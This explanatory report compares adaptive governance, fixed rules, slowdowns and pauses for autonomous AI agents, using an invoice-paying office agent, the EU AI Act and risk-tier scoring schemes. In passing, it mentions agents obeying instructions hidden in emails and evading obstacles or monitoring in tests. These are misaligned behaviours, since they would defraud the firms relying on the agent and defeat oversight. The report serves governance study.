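# Adaptive governance of autonomous AI agents, and the alternatives of slowing or pausing deployment

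## What is being governed and what the policy choices are

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and using tools without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to write software, run business tasks and do research. Much of the law that applies to agents predates their wide use. The European Union's AI Act, for example, was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024.

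Adaptive governance is one response to this mismatch. It means rules designed to change as evidence arrives, through monitoring, agreed triggers and scheduled review. Governments and companies can instead write fixed rules, whose categories and duties stay the same until a legislature or board rewrites them. They can also deliberately slow the rate at which more capable models appear, or pause a defined activity until a set date or until a condition holds. Supporters of these policies disagree about whether adaptive rules can react in time, whether the benefits of delay outweigh its drawbacks, and whether anyone will hold back while competitors do not.

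### An agent in an office

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of the EU's AI Act, defines agents as systems that independently take actions toward complex goals over time, using outside tools, with only limited or intermittent human oversight. For example, a chatbot drafts a reply to a supplier and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent sends the reply itself.

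Suppose a firm has an agent pay its suppliers. Software connects a language model to the accounts inbox, the purchasing database and the firm's bank. An invoice for $4,800 arrives by email. The agent reads it, searches the database for a matching order, compares the amounts, pays, and files a receipt. If it finds no order, it writes to the supplier, waits for an answer and tries again. The agent chooses these steps itself, and a clerk looks over the list of payments on Friday.

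How much harm this agent could do depends partly on the model. A weak model may misread invoices. A stronger one will catch more forgeries, but it may also get around an obstacle in ways its employer never thought to block. Either may follow instructions hidden in the text of an email as if the firm had given them.

The answer depends just as much on permissions. If the agent can only read the inbox and the database, a forged invoice costs the firm very little. If it can prepare payments for the clerk to approve, the firm's safety depends on how carefully the clerk checks them. If it has unlimited access to the account, it could lose all the firm's money there in an afternoon. The setting also matters. The same model with the same permissions is harmless when the "bank" is a practice ledger, and much more exposed when any stranger can write to the inbox.

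In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) try to make differences between agents measurable. They compare seven definitions of an agent from computer science and identify four properties that come in degrees: autonomy, efficacy (how far the agent can perceive and change its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality. Their autonomy scale runs from a system that can act only as its user dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. They score efficacy on a grid that combines the strength of the agent's actions with the kind of environment it acts in. A tightly limited agent that acts directly on physical objects gets the same score as a more powerful one that can affect the world only through people. The same underlying model can therefore score very differently depending on its tools and where it works. The grid has no obvious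 cell for a bank transfer, which takes effect without a person or a physical object in between. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the scores only as a first guide.

A small experiment recounted by Gardhouse and colleagues illustrates the importance of setting better than the grid does. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked, and lost money. Months later Anthropic tried again with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system then went to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is an anecdote from two offices, but it shows the same system getting different results with different people around it.

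Risk can also grow when the model, its permissions and its setting stay the same. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, point out that a single transfer of $4,800 is normal, while five in a row to the same destination look like structuring, or splitting a sum to stay under a reporting threshold. A permission check that examines each payment alone will pass all five. Their example illustrates a monitoring design that they have not yet tested in use, but the weakness of checking payments one at a time does not depend on that design.

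### What agents can do, and how widely firms use them

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their ability by "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent should complete at a given success rate, often 50%. The time horizon measures difficulty and does not directly measure how long an agent can run unattended. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November a new set of tasks put recent models at about a human work week, with the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold a year.

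These figures come mostly from work with checkable answers, such as coding. Models do worse on work that requires more judgment. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

Large firms are adopting agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that in the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, 40% of respondents from organizations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year before. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%. Firms are less sure about letting agents work unsupervised. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) describes two surveys of companies that use autonomous agents. The share that either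 allowed some changes to live systems with automated checks but no human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect differences in who responded.

### Five things a policy can restrain

Proposals to "stop" or "control" AI agents often don't specify what would stop. Policy can intervene at five points between the development of a model and the firm's bank account.

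A policy can restrain training, internal use, public release or permissions. Restraining training, for instance by capping the computing power (compute) used to train a new model, limits what any later agent could do, but it gives up harmless uses along with dangerous ones. Internal use is what a developer does with a model within the company. Permissions determine what an agent is allowed to do. For example, an office firm can decide whether its agent may pay suppliers and how much.

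Finally, it can limit the number of agents running. A flaw that causes minor bookkeeping problems in one office agent could move a great deal of money before anyone noticed if ten thousand copies shared it. Agents that deal with each other can also produce results that testing a single agent would not reveal. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes systems in which thousands of agents may have millions of interactions a day and change strategy within hours or minutes.

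Restraint at one point may have little effect at the others, and this matters most for public release. If a government halted the release of all new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, the office firm would keep its old agent. The halt would not restrict internal use, so the developer's own engineers could keep using the new model, quite possibly with fewer restrictions than any customer would have had. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that internal systems may be able to change the company's code or launch training runs.

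More than two dozen sources informed *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only or train new ones at all. Unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "[k]eeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

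Keeping a model internal removes some dangers, since criminals cannot rent it and its users are employees the company knows. But it also hides the model from outsiders, who learn about public models through user complaints, press coverage and independent research. A regulator may not know that an internal model exists.

The reach of a rule on deployment therefore depends on how it defines "deploy". In the broad sense, deployment means putting a system to any use, internal or external, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that most definitions of the term could extend beyond public or commercial release. Kwon and Casper show that two state laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define "deploy" more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party. Both laws address internal use separately, requiring large developers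 to assess the catastrophic risks it poses and send regulators confidential summaries every quarter. Neither law specifies how much internal use counts as "extensive", the threshold for when a developer must review those assessments. A federal bill introduced in 2025 has a larger gap, because its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only once a system leaves the developer's custody.

### Four responses compared

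Fixed rules, adaptive governance, a slowdown and a pause can each apply to any of the five objects. They differ in what they allow by default, who has to prove what, and what would change the rule.

| Response | Allowed by default | Who must prove what | What changes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Whatever the rules do not forbid, subject to listed duties | The developer or user shows that it meets the listed duties | A legislature or board rewrites it |
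| Adaptive governance | Activity under controls that match its risk | The developer or user shows that the controls suit the risk and keep working | A trigger (a finding or event agreed in advance) or a scheduled review |
| Slowdown | Activity at a limited rate | The developer shows that it is within the limit | Safety work catches up, or the limit proves too costly |
| Pause | Nothing within the defined activity | Whoever wants to resume shows that the restart condition holds | The date arrives, or someone meets the condition |

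For the office agent, a fixed rule might cap any single payment at $5,000, which would allow the five transfers of $4,800. An adaptive rule might start with the same cap but cut it to $500 when monitoring finds repeated payments to one account, until a reviewer has looked into the pattern. A slowdown would delay the firm's access to a more capable agent, perhaps from one year to two, and leave the cap unchanged. Under a pause on agent payments, the clerk would go back to paying invoices by hand. A pause on training would let the firm keep using its existing agent but prevent a successor from being developed.

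Writers do not always distinguish slowing from pausing. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses "slowing down" to cover reducing the general speed of progress, moving effort from riskier work to other work, and halting categories of work until strong confidence in their safety is possible. Most people would now call the last of these a pause. Someone can support the 2026 calls for pacing from inside AI companies without supporting a halt.

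The line between adaptive governance and a pause is also less sharp than the table suggests. An adaptive regime can include a rule that if an agent gets past its monitoring in a test, the company must switch it off, fix the fault and get an outside evaluator's agreement before restarting it. That rule is a pause with restart conditions, and it is the strictest setting of the regime. A general pause reverses the default. If nobody can tell whether an agent is dangerous, a general pause keeps it off, whereas most adaptive rules let it keep running under its present controls. Such inconclusive results may well become common. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own account of its November results, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

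### Collingridge's dilemma

The problem of when to act is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, argued that people can easily change a technology early in its life but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

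Collingridge's example was the car. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that in 1908 makers could have altered its design without much trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problem of lead in gasoline. Now that everyone can see the harm, so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them as well. The office agent could also become hard to change. The firm can switch it off this year and hand the invoices back to the clerk, but in five years the clerk may be gone and the suppliers may expect payment within the minute.

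Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the dilemma. His main advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that the mistake does little damage and is cheap to undo. This sounds like support for adaptive governance, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) presents Collingridge as an advocate of early governance that adapts to new evidence. Genus and Stirling argue that monitoring and the search for error are only part of his thinking. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to manage entrenchment, the process by which a technology becomes too embedded to change. A supporter of slowing down could cite those parts with as much justification.

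Croy makes the more fundamental objection that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can say how much to spend on it without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. If people could predict nothing, they would have no reason to prefer the correctable path at all. Croy's answer is that prediction comes in degrees, and that reliably foreseeing a danger can justify slower development as well as more flexible designs.

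For agents, much depends on which mistakes people can undo. If an agent wrongly pays out $4,800, the firm using it has some chance of recovering the money and can lower the agent's limit the same day. If a developer releases a model for anyone to download and later learns it is dangerous, a new rule can stop further downloads but can't remove the copies people already have.

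## Fixed rules and the case for changing them as evidence arrives

Most law consists of fixed rules. Many people want rules that are hard to change, and their reasons apply to AI agents too, though critics often say such rules fail to keep up with technology.

### Why keep a rule fixed

A firm considering whether to spend $200,000 connecting an agent to its accounts wants some assurance that the arrangement will still be legal in three years. It may put off the investment if the rules could change every few months. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, a survey of American health, safety and environmental rules, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) speculate that regulated firms want sound rules but would rather live with a bad rule than with one that keeps upsetting their plans.

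Fixed rules also make it easier to treat firms alike. If every agent payment above $5,000 needs a person's approval, an official can't quietly set the limit at $50,000 for a company with better lawyers. A regime that adjusts each agent's limit to its record has to give someone the discretion to set different limits. Such a regime is also harder to enforce. McCray and colleagues ask whether it is fair to make someone comply with a rule that the agency may soon soften or drop.

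Every scheduled revision also gives interested parties another chance to lobby for a weaker rule, and a large company can afford to take part each time. McCray and colleagues suspect that public-interest groups are wary of regular reviews because firms would have the advantage in a continuing fight over the rules.

A limit also matters most when someone badly wants to exceed it. A company whose rival has just released a better agent has a strong incentive to decide that the evidence now supports looser controls. One safeguard is a rule that automatic controls can tighten but never relax. Marín and Chaudhary propose this rule in their monitoring design because an attacker could otherwise manipulate the system into loosening its controls. They also describe how strict controls can reinforce themselves. If an agent's monitor has little data on a group of customers, it sets strict thresholds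 for them and blocks more of their transactions. It then counts those blocks as further anomalies, which keep the thresholds strict. Controls that can only tighten protect against pressure to loosen them, but they make excessive caution hard to correct.

### Rules and standards

Legal economists have worked out when it is better to settle the content of a law in advance. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, uses the example of water pollution. A rule would list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard would ban releases of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a release, which substances count. For agents, "no payment above $5,000 without a person's approval" is a rule, and "firms must keep their agents under adequate human control" is a standard.

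*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. A rule therefore pays off when the same question comes up often. Suppose working out the right payment limit costs a government $2 million more than writing a vague standard, and a clear limit saves each firm $500 in legal advice. The rule pays for itself once 4,000 firms use it. People are also more likely to follow a law if they can cheaply find out what it requires.

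This argument favors rules over standards, though people sometimes mistake it for an argument for fixed policy over adaptive policy. A standard can stay in force for a century while courts change what it means, and an agency can revise a precise rule every quarter. Most adaptive proposals for agents consist of precise, short-lived rules, so a firm knows its current limit but not next year's. But frequent revision reduces the savings that Kaplow describes. A rule that lasts three months instead of five years has a twentieth of the time to recoup the cost of writing it.

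Kaplow also points to a way to get some flexibility without amending the law. If everyone knows that courts will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, a vague standard works almost like a rule. Regularly updated public test results for agents could do the same for a requirement of "adequate" control, provided that courts deferred to them.

### The EU AI Act as a mostly fixed law

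The EU's AI Act relies heavily on lists and numbers. Its third annex is a fixed list of high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, a study of AI agents in finance, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) note that credit scoring is on the list and that the duties attached to high-risk uses are continuous. Companies must manage risks, have people oversee the system and, if they supply it, monitor it after it reaches the market.

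The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such category. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, after the technology had changed.

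The Act allows some changes without new legislation. The European Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. The Commission must consider each year whether the list needs amending. Adding a ninth area requires a new law. The Commission can also adjust the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, or designate a model that falls below it. The criteria for designation include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, so the Act does take agent-like abilities into account when assessing models.

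The Act fits agents less well at the level of the office. Its definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", which clearly covers agents. But its high-risk list classifies systems by purpose, and an agent's danger depends heavily on what it is allowed to do. Suppose the office firm lets its agent add suppliers to the bank's list of payees, where before it could pay only those the clerk had entered. A forger no longer has to impersonate a known supplier, so the firm's exposure to fraud rises sharply. The agent's category under the Act stays the same, because paying suppliers is not a listed use.

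Suppose the firm instead lets the agent decide which private customers may pay in instalments, for purchases of up to $200. The sums are trivial, but judging an individual's creditworthiness is a listed use, so the agent becomes high-risk. If its vendor never intended it for that purpose, the firm takes on the supplier's duties. The contrast makes some sense, because the list exists largely to protect people from unfair treatment by institutions, and a customer wrongly refused credit has less power to protect herself than a firm that gives its agent control of the bank account. Still, the list does not track how dangerous agents are.

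The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards firms would need were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The delay does not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. The firm offering instalments therefore has about a year before the high-risk duties apply to it.

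Civil society groups had regarded the Act as an imperfect victory. According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), they warned that changing it in response to American pressure could undermine protections they had fought hard for. Their warning is a good argument for fixed limits, but it is also evidence that writing limits into a statute does not keep them fixed, since the legislature can always amend them. A static law probably faces fewer rounds of lobbying than an adaptive one, but more may be at stake in each round.

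### From managing forests to governing agents

The case for changing rules as evidence arrives comes from ecology. In *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), the ecologist C. S. Holling and colleagues argued that nobody could predict a forest's or fishery's response well enough to get a policy right the first time, so managers should treat a policy partly as an experiment and design it so that they learn from the result. One of their cases was the spruce budworm, an insect that strips conifers in eastern Canada. Spraying saved the trees but also preserved the budworm's food, so the conditions for an outbreak persisted and spraying had to continue.

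In *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003) review how societies manage shared resources. They prefer the term "adaptive governance" to Holling's "adaptive management" because it conveys how hard control is and that the people involved differ in their values, interests and power. They compare rule-making to a race in which technology changes and people keep finding ways around the rules. They argue that fixed rules will probably fail because such rules "place too much confidence in the current state of knowledge."

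Their own examples show that adjusting rules is not enough. After northern cod nearly collapsed in the 1970s, Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles, and its scientists regularly estimated the size of the stock. The estimates looked good in the 1980s, so the government set generous catch limits and subsidized new boats. Inshore fishers, who were catching ever smaller fish, doubted the estimates, but the assessments relied on data from offshore fleets. The stock collapsed, and the government had to stop the fishing altogether. Canada had monitored the stock, set targets and adjusted its rules regularly, but it adjusted them in the wrong direction because it was not measuring the right thing.

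Maine's lobster fishery did better. Lobster fishers strongly influenced the state's rules, considered them credible and mostly obeyed them. Dietz and colleagues think this saved the fishery from destruction, though they doubt it explains the sharp rise in catches after 1986. They also list conditions that make a shared resource easier to govern, including cheap monitoring and a moderate pace of change. An office can log its AI agent's payments cheaply, but agents are changing too fast to meet the second condition.

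Regulators had begun applying these ideas to new technologies well before the current wave of AI. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation*, the report of a January 2016 conference held by the International Risk Governance Council, covers driverless cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) extends the argument to generative AI. It criticizes one-off rules on disclosure, registration and risk management as likely to end up poorly matched to the technology, but accepts that the adaptive approach also has risks.

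### How often governments have done it

McCray and colleagues looked for adaptive regulation in the US government and found few examples. They counted a program as "planned adaptation" only if the agency had committed in advance to re-evaluate a rule and also made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review. Of 32 reported initiatives, five met both conditions. These five covered air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

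Six of the failures were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. In some programs, agencies changed rules without gathering evidence on how the old ones had worked, while in others they gathered the evidence but did not change the rules. The highway safety agency, for instance, produced several studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust a rule. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties seems to be a change made without learning from evidence, since the argument was mainly about readiness and burdens on business and very little about harm from the listed uses.

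The best of the five programs was the Environmental Protection Agency's review of air quality standards, which Congress required every five years. The agency missed the deadlines, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. But the reviews did change policy. Officials first limited visible smoke. As studies linked illness to smaller particles, they moved the standard to particles under 10 micrometers and later to those under 2.5. Congress also paid for research to inform the coming reviews. Encouraging such research may be the most useful feature of a scheduled review, because few people will fund a study of a question that the government considers closed.

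All five programs separated the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 airliners and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations.

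Agencies rarely adopted such arrangements willingly. Officials told McCray and colleagues that their budgets barely covered writing new rules, and agencies risk looking weak when they reverse themselves. In *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, Bennear and Wiener (2021) write that every president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, but progress has been slow. They blame this partly on a mismatch between the purpose of a review and the institution that carries it out. The purpose may be to check whether a rule is still relevant, to improve it, or to draw lessons for future rules, and one institution may not suit all of these. Even after a successful review, firms must pay to comply again. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* argues that reviewers should weigh the costs of changing a rule along with the benefits.

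### The adaptive loop in an office

The basic procedure is to set a provisional rule, measure what happens, compare the result with a threshold, adjust the rule and record why, then repeat. By contrast, a fixed cap of $5,000 lets the office agent that has just gained permission to add new suppliers pay a new supplier up to that amount from the first day. Twelve weeks later the cap is the same, whether the agent has paid no forgers or ten.

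Under an adaptive regime, the firm might start with a $500 limit for new suppliers and have the clerk approve anything larger. *Evidence-First Regulation*, a proposal for designing rules under uncertainty, recommends separating at the outset what people can reasonably estimate, what they must learn by observation and what is a value judgment. The firm can estimate from its records how many new suppliers it will take on. It has to observe how often forgers fool the agent. How much fraud to tolerate is a value judgment that the firm cannot settle by monitoring.

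Suppose the firm decides to raise the limit to $2,000 if fewer than one payment in 100 goes to a forger. Someone with no stake in the result then telephones each new supplier to check that it is real. If she finds 300 clean payments in a row, that is fairly good evidence that the fraud rate is below 1%, because the chance of such a run at a rate of exactly 1% is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. At 25 payments a week, checking 300 takes twelve weeks. More generally, *n* clean results in a row suggest, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 3/*n*.

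If the payments pass, the firm raises the limit. If several turn out to be fraudulent, it cuts the limit or withdraws the permission. Either way, it records the reason so that the next reviewer can tell whether the reason still holds. For example, a firm that raised the limit because the clerk was phoning every supplier should lower it if she stops. The firm then repeats the process with the new limit.

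The loop works less well for rare failures. By the same arithmetic, the firm would need 30,000 clean payments, or 23 years of records, to establish that the agent empties the account less than once in 10,000 payments. A thousand firms that used the same agent and pooled their records could reach that number in under two weeks, so there is good reason for regulators or vendors to run the loop as well as single offices. But the calculation assumes that the agent and its surroundings stay the same. The count has to start again when the model changes, and forgers who learn of the $2,000 limit will start sending invoices for $1,900.

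*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) makes adaptive regulation the default, with separate measures for both difficulties. For extreme risks, it recommends working through scenarios in advance. Where people may get around a rule, it recommends preparing to cope with the harm as well as trying to prevent it.

### Whether adaptive rules do better

The most precise argument for changing rules as evidence arrives is theoretical. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out good or bad. The company can't scale back down. It learns both by scaling up and by waiting, and it may know more than the regulator. If society's payoff is *v*, the company's is *g*(*v*), where *g* is an increasing convex function with *g*(0) = 0. Roughly, the company gives gains more weight relative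 to losses than society does.

The regulator has to choose a policy without knowing what the company knows or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the best worst-case guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that the regulator revises as it learns. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it were running the technology itself. No policy can guarantee a better result, because the company might know nothing the regulator doesn't. If the company does know more, it may choose to stay below the cap. Because the company is so eager for gains, a delay it prefers will also benefit society. A permanently fixed cap is one of the policies the model allows, so it can't offer a better guarantee than the adaptive cap.

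They also show that, when there are finitely many levels of technology, this cap is the only policy with the best guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. This answers one argument for static policy, that regulators need to bind themselves in advance. But the model assumes a single company and a regulator that cares only about society's welfare and can enforce the cap perfectly. It leaves out lobbying and competition, which supply much of the practical case for fixed rules. The analysis also applies less well to a payment limit, which the firm can lower again later, than to the release of an AI model that anyone can download.

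Evidence from practice is thin. The five programs that McCray and colleagues found show that planned adaptation is feasible, and the stakes in some of them were very high. Going by the researchers' figures, limits on airborne particles accounted for about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all US federal regulation. Nobody knows how much of that benefit a fixed standard would have achieved. The comparison of cod and lobster is suggestive, but the two fisheries differed in many ways besides their rules.

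There is even less evidence about AI agents. Marín and Chaudhary's design is untested, and de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues tested parts of theirs only in two simulations. In one, a monitor that compared the agents' overall behavior with what designers expected gave a warning earlier than a monitor that waited for a prohibited outcome, but the researchers had constructed the scenario for the purpose. Defenders of fixed rules have no better evidence, because the AI Act's high-risk duties have yet to take effect and nobody can measure their effects.

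## How agents are sorted into risk tiers

An adaptive regime has to set how strictly an agent is controlled before anyone has a record of its behavior. Most proposals do this with risk tiers, which are classes of agents or uses that each carry a set of required controls. An agent's tier determines what it may do without approval and how closely someone has to check it.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how Dayos, a Singapore-based software company, sorted its internal IT requests into tiers before handing them to an agent. Dayos scored each kind of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into the lowest tier. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer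 audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Because Dayos assigned tiers to tasks, the same agent works under different controls depending on the request.

### Capability, permissions and setting

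A tier can depend on what the model can do, what the agent's owner allows it to do, or where people use it. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are based on capability and tie safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities. The EU AI Act's high-risk list sorts systems by use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) borrows a five-level scale of autonomy, which runs from a user who directs every action to one who can only watch. A tier based on only one of these factors can mislead, because the harm an agent can do depends on all three.

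*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil that rates capability and permission separately, each on five levels. Reviewers first rate what the system can do, which sets a ceiling on its autonomy. They then choose a permitted level at or below that ceiling, considering the possible harm, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who will answer for them. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, where the agent acts only when a person calls on it, the company should redesign the system.

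ExxonMobil holds two working systems one level below their ceilings. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt other data, so a person approves the consequential steps. The other helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company lets it only advise, partly because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the part is in a well. Zheng and colleagues give no figures on whether either restriction has prevented a failure.

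More autonomy does not always mean more danger. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) defines five autonomy tiers partly by who or what takes over when an agent cannot continue. An agent in the highest tier that falls back on a tested safe state may be safer than one in the tier below that hands over to an unreliable person. For example, the firm may be better off if the office agent freezes all payments when it cannot continue than if it emails a clerk who is away.

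### The Agency-Risk Index

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, a design for supervising agents that came out of the bank Barclays, turn the assessment into a number. Their Agency-Risk Index (ARI) has three dimensions: autonomy, meaning how far the agent carries out long tasks independently; adaptability, or how far it changes its behavior in response to feedback; and continuity, or how much it carries over from one session to the next. Each dimension has four criteria, and a reviewer scores each criterion from 0 to 3. An agent with no memory between interactions scores 0 for memory, for example. Dividing a dimension's points by 12 gives a score between 0 and 1, and the index is the plain average:

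ARI = (autonomy + adaptability + continuity) / 3

An agent that scores 0.25 or less has "basic agency". It is "semi-agentic" if it scores up to 0.50, "highly capable" up to 0.75, and "fully agentic" above 0.75.

Wang and colleagues weight the dimensions equally, rather than the individual criteria, because they say each dimension calls for a different kind of oversight. But every dimension has four criteria, so both methods give the same index, the total points divided by 36. The tier cut-offs are 9, 18 and 27 points. In one of their examples, a customer-support agent starts rewriting refund policies and its index becomes 0.71. Whole-number scores can't produce 0.71, since 25 points give 0.69 and 26 give 0.72. Both are in the third tier, so the error doesn't change the agent's tier.

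The office agent might score as follows.

| Dimension | Reason | Points (of 12) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Plans and pays without approval, but can't set itself new goals | 11 | 0.92 |
| Adaptability | Adjusts to suppliers' replies, but keeps the same methods | 5 | 0.42 |
| Continuity | Remembers suppliers and open invoices | 6 | 0.50 |
| Index | | 22 of 36 | 0.61 |

At about 0.6, the office agent is in the third tier, "highly capable". Wang and colleagues do not list every control for each tier, but MI9 uses more of its components and monitors agents more often in higher tiers. In the third tier, the support agent got closer monitoring and "drift detection", which compares an agent's behavior with its own past behavior when pursuing the same goal. The office agent would get both, and would face a harsher response than a lower-tier agent for the same violation.

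The agent needs six more points to reach the fourth and highest tier. A higher autonomy score can add only one, but full marks for continuity would add exactly six, so a much better long-term memory would raise the agent's score to the required 0.78.

Removing the agent's payment limit, however, would not raise its score. Wang and colleagues consider money at risk and ease of recovery separately from the index, when deciding how forcefully to intervene. They suggest treating a potential loss under $10,000 as low risk and one over $100,000 as high. A firm that relied on the index alone would put its agent in the same tier whether the agent could spend $500 or empty the account. Averaging also lets low scores offset a high one. An agent with the maximum score for autonomy and zero for the other dimensions scores 0.33 overall, which puts it in the second-lowest tier.

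Wang and colleagues give no evidence for setting the cut-offs at the quarter points. They tested how well MI9 detected violations in 1,033 simulated scenarios, but did not check whether agents with higher scores do more harm.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for financial institutions that does count the stakes:

*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

Here *I* is the worst harm a wrong output could do, rated from 1 to 10, and *A* is the agent's autonomy, rated from 1 to 5. *T* is the total score for the agent's tools, capped at 20. Each tool scores from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for an irreversible action such as a wire transfer. The tiers are numbered in the opposite order from MI9's, so Tier 1 is the most dangerous. It starts at a score of 28.5, and Tier 2 starts at 15.2.

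Suppose the office agent has an impact of 6 and an autonomy of 4, meaning it refers exceptions to a person but nobody reviews routine payments. It reads two internal sources, files receipts, emails suppliers and transfers money, which gives it a tool score of 13.5. Its total score is 14.4 for impact and autonomy plus 5.4 for tools, or 19.8, in the middle tier. If the clerk approves every action, autonomy drops to 1 and the total to 9.0, in the lowest tier. If the firm instead removes the payment limit and impact rises to 10, the total becomes 29.4, in the top tier.

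This fits common sense better than the ARI does, but it depends heavily on the impact rating. The unlimited agent would score 27.0 and stay in the middle tier if its impact were rated 9 instead of 10. The head of the business line assigns that rating and may well want the agent to run with as few checks as possible. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore require the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign it.

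### When agents depend on each other

Both scores rate one agent at a time. Suppose the office splits its agent's work between two agents, one that looks up suppliers' bank details and one that makes the payments. The lookup agent only reads data, so it falls in a low tier and gets light checks. If it returns the wrong account number, the payment agent can follow all its rules and still send the money to a stranger.

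Narayanan and Nagaraj map a firm's agents as a network, with an arrow from each agent to those that use its output. When an agent fails its tests, their system blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. They simulated 17 agents at a financial firm and forced a failure in a top-tier agent that directs trades. The system blocked the six agents that depended on it, three in the middle tier and three in the lowest, and left the other ten running.

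They also add 15 points to an agent's score for each failed agent upstream and 5 for each blocked one. The score of an agent that only formats reports rose from 4.8 to 29.8, above the threshold for the top tier, although the agent itself had not changed. The new score does not formally change the agent's tier, but it shows staff how far the failure has reached.

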